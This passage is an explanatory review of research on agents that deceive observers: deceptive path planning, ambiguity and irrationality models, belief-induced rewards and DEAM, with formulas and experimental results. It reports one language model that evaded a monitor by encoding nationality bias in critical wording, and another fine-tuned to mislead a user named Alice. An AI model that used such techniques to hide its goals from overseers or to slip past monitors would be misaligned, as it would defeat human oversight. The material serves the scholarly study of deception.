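# How trained agents use models of their observers to deceive

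## What it means to deceive with a model of the observer

Artificial agents can mislead the people and programs that watch them. Researchers have studied this in route planners, game-playing programs and language models, and much of the work concerns how well an agent can predict what a watcher will conclude from its behaviour. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations, with a best route to each. He avoids these routes and follows a road that makes some progress towards all three destinations, so that a person tracking the car cannot tell where it is going. If he then turns right, the tracker can probably rule out one destination, but his route is still consistent with the other two.

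The tracker is an *observer*, meaning anyone or anything that watches an agent's behaviour and forms beliefs from it. An observer can also be a *goal recognizer* (a program that assigns probabilities to an agent's possible goals from its actions), an opponent at cards, the user of a chatbot, or an *overseer*, who judges, corrects or trains an AI system. An *observer model* is whatever the agent, or the process that trained it, uses to predict what the observer will believe or do. The driver has at least a rough observer model, since he must have some idea which roads the tracker would think lead to the station.

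*Deception* is behaviour that causes or maintains a false belief in an observer because this serves the agent's objective. Liu and colleagues draw on the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who describe deception more neutrally as "the distortion of perceived reality". In their theory, there are only two ways to deceive: showing something false (*simulation*) and hiding something true (*dissimulation*). The driver on the shared road dissimulates. He would have simulated if he had driven straight towards the opera and doubled back to the station at the last moment.

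*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines simulation and dissimulation numerically. The observer assigns a probability to every possible goal after each step the agent takes. A step is truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable than every other goal, and otherwise deceptive. For example, if the observer gives the real destination 0.5 and two others 0.3 and 0.2, the step is truthful. If all three have a probability of one third, the agent is dissimulating. If the real destination has 0.2 and a false one has 0.6, the agent is also simulating, and the difference of 0.4 measures the degree of simulation. In the paper's example, a convoy carries a VIP to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches. Simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, whereas dissimulation leaves the controller to guess, and she may guess correctly.

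A tracker who gives each of three destinations a one-in-three chance lacks a true belief but does not, strictly speaking, hold a false one. When beliefs come in degrees, the workable reading is that a belief is false if the person holding it does not consider the truth more likely than every alternative. Masters and Sardina's rule amounts to this.

### States, rewards and orders of belief

Many deceptive agents get their behaviour from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts. The usual mathematical frame is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (for the driver, the junctions where he might be), a set of actions (the turns he can take), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a *reward* $r$ for each such move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards worth less than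 early ones. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

A *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent with a good Q-function acts well by choosing the action with the highest value. Suppose that arriving gives a reward of 100 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. A destination ten moves away is then worth $100 \times 0.95^{10}$, about 60, and a detour of two extra moves reduces this to about 54. The driver therefore loses about six points by taking an ambiguous route. An ordinary reward function gives him no reason to accept that loss, because it does not take the tracker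 into account. For deception to be worth learning, the reward has to depend, directly or indirectly, on what an observer believes or does.

Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's beliefs *theory of mind*, and they divide it into orders. A driver with no theory of mind treats the tracker as part of the traffic. At first order, he represents what she believes, such as "she thinks I am going to the opera." At second order, he represents what she believes about his own or a third party's beliefs, such as "she thinks that I think nobody is following me." A tracker who interprets the detour as a show put on for her is also reasoning at second order, because she is considering what the driver expects her to conclude. A driver who prepares for such a tracker needs third-order reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes deceptive agents difficult to design. The observer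 may be naive, alert to deception, or somewhere in between, and a plan optimised against one kind of observer is the best plan only if the real observer reasons that way, which they think is unlikely.

An observer model does not require theory of mind. For example, an agent can predict that a guard will look up at a noise without modeling what the guard believes.

### Where the observer model sits

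In the most straightforward design, the agent uses its observer model while it acts. Masters and Sardina make the model part of the planning problem, alongside the map, the start, the real goal and the list of possible goals. At any location, their planner can calculate how probable each destination would seem to a watcher and use this to choose a path. The model is *explicit*, meaning that it is a separate component that predicts something about the observer, and an engineer can replace it. If the watcher learns of a hotel booking, that information can be added to the planner, and the convoy's route can change the same afternoon.

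A designer can also use the observer model only to compute a reward during training. Liu and colleagues describe a *belief-induced reward*, a notion they take from Ornik and Topcu, which depends on what the observer believes as well as on the state and the action. A typical version is a weighted sum,

$$L = (1-\omega)\, r + \omega\, d,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ measures how deceived the observer is, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deception matters. Imagine a driver who learns in a simulator where a goal recognizer guesses his destination after every turn, and who earns extra whenever its guess is wrong. Once training ends, the engineers can delete the recognizer. Unless the observer's beliefs are among the policy's inputs, the finished driver has nothing to look up. He makes the turns that used to fool the recognizer, and he goes on making them in front of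 a tracker who reasons quite differently.

Finally, there may be no separate component that models the observer at any stage. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and, once outside, plays in the garden. The owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Its habit fits the owner's reactions, and in that sense the observer model is *implicit* in the policy. They also discuss a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025. One copy of the model summarises loan applications and a second copy decides from the summary. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The summarising copy came to describe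 disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still indicated to the second copy which applicants were disfavoured. This might be planned concealment or a reflex picked up in training. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

The natural test for an observer model is to change what the observer believes and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. A dog that keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner is probably following a conditioned routine. Stopping is weaker evidence that the dog models its owner, because it may merely have learned that frowning people do not open doors. A method's label can also mislead. Liu and colleagues say that their methods have no explicit model of an observer, yet one of them, the ambiguity model, calculates at each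 step how probable each candidate goal would look to the observer. Under the usage adopted here, that is an observer model that the agent consults while acting, although it is not fitted to any particular observer.

An agent that models its observer may still have no reason to mislead it. The driver of a convoy's lead car might do the same calculation as the Paris driver to make the destination obvious to the cars behind. A fugitive has a strong reason to mislead the police but may not know what they infer from his movements. The dog has been rewarded for misleading its owner but may not represent any of the owner's beliefs. Having an observer model, having a reason to mislead and having been rewarded for misleading are separate facts about an agent, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

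### Misleading without an observer model

Some things mislead without any prediction of the observer. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is near. Smith and colleagues, adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson drew up for animals in 1986, class this as passive deception, because the insect cannot stop. Predators did shape the insect's body over generations, much as the owner shaped the dog, but the insect has no policy for its looks, because nothing in it selects an appearance according to the circumstances. Smith and colleagues also put the generator of a generative adversarial network in this class. The generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. This case is less clear-cut, since the second network did act as an observer during training.

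A speaker can also say false things without regard to what the hearer believes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a speaker whose output is determined by two coin flips. One decides whether the output says a system "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and the other whether it says the system "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output describes a trader who cheats and conceals it. Neither coin responds to the user, and weighting the coins to produce this result more often would not change that. Smith and colleagues cite a real example, a language model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model responds to the name and most likely has no aim of getting Alice to believe anything in particular.

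A chatbot with no access to the literature might invent a plausible reference and impress the user by accident. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) do not count this as deception, even though the error happened to be beneficial. They look for a false signal that becomes more likely as its benefit rises, that recurs and strengthens in similar contexts, and that demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. Inventing references can become a strategy by these criteria if it keeps getting good ratings and training reinforces whatever gets them, although the model may still contain no prediction of any reader.

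### Whether a machine can believe or intend

What "belief" and "objective" mean for machines is disputed. On one philosophical view, an agent believes something only if it has an internal structure representing it. Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Given any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, an observer can often infer the third. This works tolerably well with animals, because hunger and fear are safe guesses about what motivates them. With language models, they argue, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A model's apparent beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, and in plain conversation it takes no action that could contradict its words, whereas a person can be caught acting against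 what they said.

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, raises the same worry based on how language models produce text. They usually pick each word at random from a list of weighted candidates, so a model that strongly favours the truth will occasionally print a falsehood. A model may also favour a falsehood for reasons unrelated to any gain. His test compares two errors about a simulated stock trade: denying a trade that took place, which protects the profits, and confessing to a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. Only a model that favours the profitable falsehood in particular gives evidence that the advantage of misleading influences its answer. Even then, he argues, the model may be following a strategy supplied by the prompt or the training data.

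That last point matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a machine has motives of its own, but less for trained agents in general. Their objectives always come from outside, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows this.

Others try to define deception without intent. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs to accomplish some outcome other than the truth. Chen and colleagues require that the receiver's action benefit the sender, that the action be rational given the receiver's belief, and that this belief differ from the sender's. They present this definition as free of assumptions about the machine's mind, but the last requirement depends on what the sender believes.

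Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, meet the problem by giving belief and intent behavioural meanings. They work in causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions, chance events and payoffs influence one another. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition $\phi$ when

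1. the deceiver brings about what the target decides or does, and does so intentionally;
2. $\phi$ is false, but the target believes it;
3. the deceiver does not itself believe $\phi$.

An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed $\phi$ to be true and would act differently if it observed $\phi$ to be false. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if it chooses its policy for the sake of that outcome, which means that an alternative policy would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose the tracker sends a colleague to wait at the opera because the car seems to be heading there, while the driver's real goal is the station. If the colleague were going to wait at the opera whatever happened, the driver could just as well take the shortest road to the station, so he intentionally caused the tracker's decision. The tracker acts as though the car were bound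 for the opera and the driver does not, so all the conditions for deception hold.

The whining dog also passes, because it would have no reason to whine if the door were guaranteed to open. Ward and colleagues' definition therefore usefully covers agents with no explicit observer model. But it fits pure ambiguity badly, because a tracker who spreads her bets evenly over three destinations does not act as though any false proposition were true.

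A workable definition for trained agents keeps the behavioural approach and allows degrees of belief. The observer's belief is whatever best predicts what the observer does. The agent's objective is the goal its designers gave it or the reward that training optimised, which does not imply that the machine wants anything. Whether the agent misleads the observer "because this serves the agent's objective" can then be tested by removing the advantage of the false belief, letting the agent plan or train again, and checking whether the misleading behaviour stops. The Paris driver would go back to the shortest road. The model that gives Alice wrong answers would continue to do so, because its training rewarded wrong answers whether or not she believed them.

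## Hiding a goal from a goal recognizer

To hide a destination, a planner needs a model of how observers infer destinations. Most research on the problem uses *cost-based goal recognition*, which assumes that travellers choose efficient routes. Someone on a road that would be a poor way to reach the opera is probably not going there. In 2010, Ramirez and Geffner turned this idea into a calculation. For each possible goal, their method finds the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes everything the observer has seen, and subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost plan that omits at least some of it. The lower the difference, the more probable the goal. Older recognizers compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans, whereas this method needs only an ordinary planning program.

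On a map, Masters and Sardina get almost the same probabilities from a much simpler formula,

$$\text{costdif}(s,g,n) = \text{optc}(n,g) - \text{optc}(s,g),$$

where $s$ is the start, $g$ a possible goal, $n$ the agent's current location and optc the cost of the cheapest route between two places. Suppose the Paris driver starts 10 km from the station and 12 km from the opera, which are 6 km apart. He drives 5 km straight towards the station, which leaves him 5 km from it and 9 km from the opera. The cost difference is −5 for the station and −3 for the opera, so the station is more probable. He has put 5 km of the journey to the station behind him, but only 3 km of the journey to the opera.

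The formula uses only the start and the current location, so an engineer can compute the probabilities for every junction before the driver sets off, producing a kind of heat map. For the same reason, the route taken doesn't affect the probabilities. A driver who has circled the opera three times gets the same probabilities as one who is just passing it, though few human trackers would treat the two alike.

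### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina use this calculation to plan deceptive paths. Their planner looks for a path on which the real goal seems no more probable to the observer than some other goal for as long as possible. The *last deceptive point* is the point on a path after which the real goal seems most probable to the observer. Every path has one, because the observer eventually sees the agent stop at its goal.

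An agent benefits from a late last deceptive point, but counting steps is a poor way to measure lateness because an agent can prolong the deception by circling a false goal without getting any closer to its real one. Masters and Sardina therefore use *path completion*, which is how much the lowest cost of reaching the real goal has fallen since the start. This is the cost difference with its sign reversed.

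There is a limit to how far an agent can get. Around the real goal lies a zone in which that goal is always the most probable, whatever route the agent took. Let $a$ be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, $b$ the cheapest cost from the start to a false goal, and $c$ the cost between the two goals. On the road between the goals, the two are equally probable at a distance of

$$\beta = \frac{a + c - b}{2}$$

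from the real one. For the Paris driver, this is $(10+6-12)/2 = 2$ km. At that point he is 4 km from the opera and has made 8 km of progress towards each destination. He can keep the recognizer wrong or undecided until then, but no route will hide the last 2 km. With several false goals, the smallest $\beta$ applies, and since a map has junctions only in certain places, the true limit may be slightly larger.

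The planner can also use the formula to choose a decoy. A decoy helps most when it is close to the real goal and further from the start than the real goal is. If the opera were the nearer destination, at 10 km, and the station were 12 km away, the limit would be 4 km instead of 2. If the real goal lies on the shortest route to the decoy, $\beta$ is zero, and the driver can take the shortest route to the goal and leave the recognizer undecided until he parks.

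Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems from computer-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. Every strategy's path passes through a target junction just outside the limit, on the route between the real goal and the best decoy. The table's last two columns give the share of paths that were still deceptive halfway to the limit and just before it.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
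|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path (no deception) | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy, then to the real goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path through the target junction | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy where routes allow | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful location | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first makes the path 74% longer than the shortest one. A path that avoids truthful locations deceives the recognizer just as consistently and is only 15% longer than the shortest. This path took hundreds of times longer to compute, mainly because the program calculated the probabilities during planning, and a heat map prepared in advance would remove most of that delay. Even the shortest path was deceptive at the halfway mark in 40% of cases, because a direct route to one place is often a reasonable route to another.

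The two perfect scores are little evidence of how well the paths would fool people. Masters and Sardina planned the paths with one version of the cost-based recognizer and scored them with the other, so a path built to fool the recognizer was bound to do well. On the decoy-first path, the recognizer goes on favouring the decoy all the way to the target junction, but as Masters and Sardina point out, a person who sees the agent reach the decoy and carry on will immediately rule it out. They assume a rational observer who does not expect deception, which they think is reasonable for a first encounter.

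### Making the observer's belief part of the state

Path planning of this kind needs a complete map on which the result of every action is certain. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives a more general treatment using Markov decision processes, where outcomes can be uncertain. The belief-induced reward, $L(s, B, a)$, depends on the state $s$, the observer's belief $B$ and the agent's action $a$. The paper's running example is a gang of robbers on a grid with three banks. The robbers get 10 at their target bank if the police suspect a different one, and −10 if the police suspect the right one. The reward is zero everywhere else.

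The cops' beliefs follow a fixed rule. After each move, they keep their current suspicion with probability $1-p$. Otherwise they choose at random among the banks that the move brought closer, or keep their suspicion if it brought none closer. The rule is crude, but the cops will eventually identify the right bank if the robbers take the shortest path there and stay.

Ornik and Topcu then treat the belief as part of the state. A grid of 100 squares with three possible suspicions becomes a decision process with 300 states, each pairing a position with a belief. Standard methods can find the best policy for this process, and that policy can prescribe different actions on the same square. Robbers next to their target bank can walk in if the cops suspect another bank, and otherwise head towards that other bank. This works only if the next belief depends on just the current belief and the latest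 move, as it does in many learning methods.

The robbers also need to know a great deal about what the cops believe, how they update those beliefs and how they will act on them. Ornik and Topcu offer a remedy for uncertainty about each. If the robbers don't know the cops' current belief, they can track a probability for every belief the cops might hold. If they are unsure how the cops update their beliefs, they can choose the policy that does best against the worst updating rule in some set. If they are unsure what the cops will do, they can plan for the lowest possible reward. These remedies still depend on assumptions about the cops. Robbers who start with a badly wrong guess about what the cops believe can follow the optimal policy for that guess and collect very little.

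Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, write the resulting *deceptive Markov decision process* as

$$(S, A, T, \mathcal{R}, r, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{L}, \gamma).$$

The states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $T$, reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are those of an ordinary decision process. The definition adds a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions (the real one and at least one fake), a set $\mathcal{B}$ of observer beliefs, and the belief-induced reward $\mathcal{L}$. Because the agent hides a reward function, the definition also covers goals that are not locations. It leaves the designer to decide how to predict the beliefs, how to score them for deceptiveness and how much of the ordinary reward to give up for a better score.

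### The ambiguity model

Liu and colleagues make these choices in their *ambiguity model*, which starts with one Q-function for each candidate reward function. The Paris driver would have one set of values for going to the station and another for going to the opera. For path planning, Liu and colleagues compute the Q-functions by *value iteration*, which works out the value of every state from a full description of the environment.

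As the agent moves, it adds up how far each of its actions fell short of the best action for each candidate $r_i$:

$$\Delta_{i}(\vec{o}) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\vec{o}} \left( Q_{i}(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_{i}(s,a') \right),$$

where $\vec{o}$ is everything the observer has seen. The sum is zero if the behaviour so far is perfect for that candidate and negative if it is not. A *Boltzmann distribution*, in which probability falls off exponentially as the shortfall grows, turns the sums into probabilities:

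$$P(r_i \mid \vec{o}) = \frac{P(r_i)\, e^{\Delta_i(\vec{o})}}{\sum_j P(r_j)\, e^{\Delta_j(\vec{o})}}.$$

Here $P(r_i)$ is the candidate's prior probability, before the agent has moved. Liu and colleagues multiply by the prior after normalising, so their probabilities do not add up to 1. The formula above corrects this.

For every action it might take next, the agent computes what these probabilities would become. It then takes the action that leaves the observer most uncertain. In Lewis and Miller's statement of the rule,

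$$\pi(\vec{o}, s) = \underset{a \in A^+}{\arg\max}\; -\sum_{i} P(r_i \mid \vec{o} \cup (s,a))\, \log_2 P(r_i \mid \vec{o} \cup (s,a)).$$

The agent maximises Shannon entropy, which is highest when all candidate goals are equally probable. Liu and colleagues' equation minimises it instead, which would make the agent's goal as easy to recognise as possible. This contradicts their explanation, so the sign appears to be a mistake.

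Suppose the Paris driver loses one point per kilometre, there is no discounting, and the tracker starts with equal probabilities for the station and the opera. After he drives 5 km straight towards the station, his sum is 0 for the station and −2 for the opera, because he has driven 5 km to get only 3 km closer to the opera. The station's probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. If he had instead taken a 6 km road that brought him 4 km closer to both, both sums would be −2, each destination would have a probability of 0.5, and the entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum for two destinations. Under the ambiguity model, he would take the second road.

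The sums reproduce the earlier cost differences. Without discounting and with fixed road costs, the sum for a goal equals the agent's progress towards it minus the distance the agent has driven. That distance is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving only progress. On a simple map, the ambiguity model therefore ranks goals in the same order as Masters and Sardina's recognizer. Its advantage is that Q-functions also exist for tasks without maps or distances.

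An agent that only maximised entropy might never reach its real goal. The set $A^+$ therefore contains only actions that increase the expected reward from the real goal by more than a threshold $\delta$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0. They also drop a false goal from the entropy calculation when an action would clearly lead away from it, and reconsider it at every later step. On one of their maps, an agent without this pruning zigzagged from left to right as it tried to stay ambiguous between all the goals. With pruning, the agent gave up one false goal at each of three turns and took a shorter path. Once only the real goal is left, the agent heads straight for it, and the moment before this is its last deceptive point.

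### Whose beliefs does the model predict?

Later researchers disagree with Liu and colleagues that this calculation involves no explicit observer model. Lewis and Miller discuss it under the heading of modelling observer beliefs and call the result a proxy for those beliefs. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, say that the ambiguity model assumes the agent knows the observer's model. Lewis and Miller's description is the most accurate, because the agent uses its own value functions as a substitute for the observer's beliefs. It predicts that the worse a road would be for the agent itself, the more suspicious the tracker will find it.

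Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity is a robust way to deceive, because an action that moves the agent equally towards two goals makes them indistinguishable whatever method the observer uses. This is plausible if the agent and the observer agree about what counts as progress. But if the driver knows of a tunnel to the opera and the tracker does not, a road that the driver thinks leads equally towards the opera and the station may look to the tracker like the road to the station.

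The scale of the rewards also determines how confident the modelled observer is, because the formula has no separate setting for how much the observer infers from a detour. If every reward were ten times larger, the −2 in the example would become −20, and the modelled tracker would be practically certain that the station was the goal, even though the roads were the same.

### The irrationality model

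Liu and colleagues' other method, the *irrationality model*, attacks the assumption that travellers are sensible. It gives a sequence of actions an irrationality score of

$$IM(\vec{o}) = 1 - \max_{i} \Delta_{i}(\vec{o}),$$

which is 1 if the behaviour is perfect for at least one candidate goal and higher if it is poor for all of them. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\, Q'_r(s,a) + \alpha\, IM(\vec{o}\cdot(s,a)),$$

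where $Q'_r$ is the real goal's Q-value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how irrationally the agent behaves. At $\alpha = 0$ it is honest. At 0.15 and 0.3 on one test map, it moved away from both possible destinations. If a detour is about equally bad for every goal, the shortfalls largely cancel and the recognizer learns little from it.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pac-Man maps, using a naive cost-based recognizer. Their main measure was the simulation score, which averages Masters and Sardina's degree of simulation over the path. The honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguity model −0.16. The irrationality model scored −0.13 with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and −0.009 with a higher $\alpha$. The paper reports this higher value as 0.5 in the description of the experiment but 0.6 in the results.

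All of these averages are negative, so the real goal was still slightly ahead of its nearest rival on average. The ambiguity model cut the real goal's lead from 24 percentage points to 16, a difference that was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). The strongest irrationality model almost eliminated the lead, but its paths were in some cases more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model's paths were the shortest of any deceptive agent's. The simulation score also doesn't measure how odd the agent looks. A driver who heads into an empty corner of the city may keep his destination secret but still attract a lot of attention.

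### Learning to be ambiguous without a map

Value iteration gives accurate values everywhere, including on roads that no honest traveller would use. A *model-free* agent has no description of its environment and learns values only from experience, so its estimates are good for places it visits often and poor elsewhere. Lewis and Miller found that this matters a lot to the ambiguity model in practice, although in principle it should not, since the model only needs Q-functions.

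The trouble comes from training a separate learner for each candidate goal. One learner practises going to the station and the other practises going to the opera, but the deceptive path runs between the two honest routes, through streets that neither has explored much. When Lewis and Miller plotted where the learners had been, the heavily visited areas hardly overlapped with the final deceptive path. Once the agent leaves those areas, it picks actions that neither hide its goal nor bring it closer, and sometimes it never arrives.

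Their replacement, the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* (DEAM), uses the deceptive policy during training. At every step, the learner for each candidate goal proposes an action. DEAM discards proposals that do too little for the real goal, computes how much entropy each remaining one would leave in the observer's beliefs, and favours the one that would leave the most. The agent carries out the chosen action, and every learner updates from the result using its own goal's reward. Training therefore focuses on the streets that the deceptive agent will use.

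DEAM at first chooses among proposals at random, with a mild preference for high entropy, and strengthens that preference as training goes on. If it always took the highest-entropy proposal from the start, when value estimates are unreliable, a learner whose values happened to be large would tend to have its proposals chosen too often. That learner would then collect more reward, its values would grow, and its proposals would be chosen even more often. DEAM also works when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as every combination of speed and direction, because it compares only one proposal per candidate goal.

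In tests with a passive observer, DEAM reached the real goal at 1.1 times the optimal path cost, compared with 1.6 times for the model-free ambiguity model. DEAM settled on a stable path after about 70% of the allotted training, which was 2.4 million steps with three goals and 3 million with five. The ambiguity model never settled, and in the training curves, which average over all settings, its path cost was still about four times the optimum at the end.

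At a given percentage of the path, DEAM did not hide its goal significantly better than the other ambiguity agents. All of them kept the real goal's probability below the honest agent's. DEAM's advantage was mostly efficiency, though it also took fewer steps after the last deceptive point, when its goal was exposed. A low probability for the real goal means little if the agent never reaches it. In the continuous environment, the older method appeared to be the most deceptive towards the end only because it often failed to reach the goal. DEAM had a similar problem when Lewis and Miller loosened its pruning threshold, as it wandered between the candidate goals without reaching the real one.

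DEAM rewards each learner only for reaching its own candidate goal, not for misleading the observer. The deception comes entirely from the rule that chooses between the learners' proposals, so checking the rewards for signs of deception would not reveal it. An engineer could make the driver honest without retraining it by replacing that rule with "always follow the station's learner", although the driver would have had less practice on the direct route.

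### An observer with adjustable expectations

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describe the observer explicitly. Their observer has prior beliefs about the goal, a cost function that represents what a sensible agent would try to avoid, and a parameter $\alpha$ that says how much inefficiency to expect. (This is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the irrationality model.) Leaving out discounting, the observer expects an agent with goal $G$ to reach it by a policy that minimises

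$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) - \alpha H(\pi(s_t,\cdot))\right],$$

where $c$ is the cost of an action and $H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how randomly the agent chooses. This is a *maximum-entropy* model. With $\alpha$ near zero, the observer expects the cheapest route and nothing else. With a large $\alpha$, it expects aimless wandering. The resulting prediction is approximately

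$$P(G \mid s_1, s_T) \propto e^{V_G(s_T) - V_G(s_1)}\, P(G),$$

where $V_G(s)$ is the value that the observer attaches to being in state $s$ for an agent going to $G$. Again the prediction depends on progress from the start to the current state, but $\alpha$ now supplies the setting that the ambiguity model lacks.

Savas and colleagues express deception as a penalty that the planner minimises while still reaching the real goal with the highest achievable probability. For exaggeration, their term for simulation, the penalty in each state is 1 plus the real goal's probability minus that of the most probable decoy. For ambiguity, it is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals. They solve the problem by *linear programming*, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action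 in each state. The solution is the best possible for the given observer. Because some states may carry no penalty, a second optimisation picks the quickest of the equally deceptive policies so that the agent does not linger.

Changing $\alpha$ on a small grid shows how much the best way to deceive depends on the observer. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the agent only has to avoid the squares an efficient traveller would use. As the observer tolerates more inefficiency, the agent has to go closer to the decoy to give the same impression. When $\alpha$ is 20 or more, the agent stops deceiving and takes the shortest path, because an observer who expects random movement learns nothing from any path and so cannot be misled.

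Savas and colleagues also tested their paths on 320 online participants, who saw part of a path on a grid with two possible goals and guessed the destination. The exaggerated paths produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as a robot-motion method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa that improves a path through small local changes. Masters and Sardina's decoy-first strategy also produced more wrong guesses than either of those two. In a second study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the exaggerated paths did significantly better than the decoy-first paths. They did not produce significantly more wrong guesses than the local method, but participants who saw them were less likely to name the real goal even as their second choice.

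These studies are better evidence than a score from the recognizer used to plan the path. However, each covers only one grid, and in the second study the decoy-first path was the same as the shortest path, so it was unlikely to deceive anyone. Savas and colleagues also left out Masters and Sardina's best strategy, which avoids truthful locations.

Their largest example plans a trip through Manhattan, with travel times based on real speed data. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, it took a shortest route. When it had 40 minutes, it first headed towards a decoy on the other side of the road network. Throughout, the agent knows the observer's cost function and $\alpha$. Savas and colleagues leave the effect of errors in these to future work.

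### Training one policy for many maps

Each of these methods has to plan or train again for a new problem. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained policies that transfer to maps not used in training. A graph neural network passes information between neighbouring points on a graph, such as the junctions on a road map, so the same network can run on maps of any size. The agent receives only the part of the map within a few steps of its position. For each location there, it receives the distances to the real goal and the decoy, whether it has visited that location before, and the time left.

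The agent earns 1 for reaching the real goal and loses 1 for missing the deadline. It also earns a deception bonus the first time it enters each location, but forfeits all its bonuses if it misses the deadline. Fatemi and colleagues trained one policy to exaggerate and another to be ambiguous, using only six small grids. Without further training, both policies produced recognisably deceptive paths on larger grids and through a simulated forest with continuous movement. An operator can adjust the deception by moving the deadline. With no time to spare, the exaggerating policy takes the shortest path, and with 30, 60 or 90 extra steps it makes progressively larger detours. However, the evidence that the policies work in new environments is mostly plotted paths, and for the unseen grids Fatemi and colleagues hand-picked the start and goal positions to show the policies at their best.

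The exaggeration bonus comes from Savas and colleagues' observer, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. Training therefore rewards the policy for misleading, but the finished policy keeps no explicit observer model, which is the opposite of DEAM.

The ambiguity bonus does not involve a predicted belief even in training. The belief-based version gave too weak a signal far from the goals, so Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with one that is highest where the agent is equally far from the real goal and the decoy. A cost-based recognizer uses a slightly different measure, which is how much closer the agent has come to each goal. If the Paris driver is 7 km from both the station and the opera, the bonus is at its maximum. But he has come 3 km closer to the station and 5 km closer to the opera, so by the ambiguity model's formula the tracker should give the opera a probability of 0.88.

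## Observers that act, suspect or learn

Most of the planners described so far assume an observer who watches without interfering, takes behaviour at face value and remembers nothing of earlier trips. Researchers have also tested deceptive agents on observers who chase them, expect deception or learn from each journey. The agents often do worse against these observers than their scores against a passive recognizer would suggest.

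### A pirate who races the agent

Lewis and Miller tested an observer that acts on its guesses about the agent's goal. In their test, based on a scenario that Nichols and colleagues published in 2022, the agent carries an asset to its goal while the observer, a pirate, tries to catch it there. The pirate runs a goal recognizer on the agent's moves and always heads for the goal that currently seems most probable. Both start at random positions and move one step at a time. Lewis and Miller ran ten trials in each of 72 settings, 720 in all.

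The capture rates below are for the 40 settings on grids, which account for 400 of the trials. The other two columns come from the same grids with a passive observer.

| Agent | Average probability of the real goal | Steps after the last deceptive point | Captured by the pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAM | 0.62 | 24.9 | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model, with a full map | 0.65 | 21.8 | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 0.74 | 29.0 | 64.5% |
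| Ambiguity model, model-free | 0.61 | 80.0 | 79.5% |

The model-free ambiguity agent had the lowest average probability for its real goal, yet the pirate caught it most often. It wandered through streets it had hardly explored in training, so even a pirate who started in the wrong direction had time to overtake it. The number of steps an agent takes with its goal exposed better indicates whether it will be caught than the average probability does, because it measures how long the pirate has to act on a correct belief.

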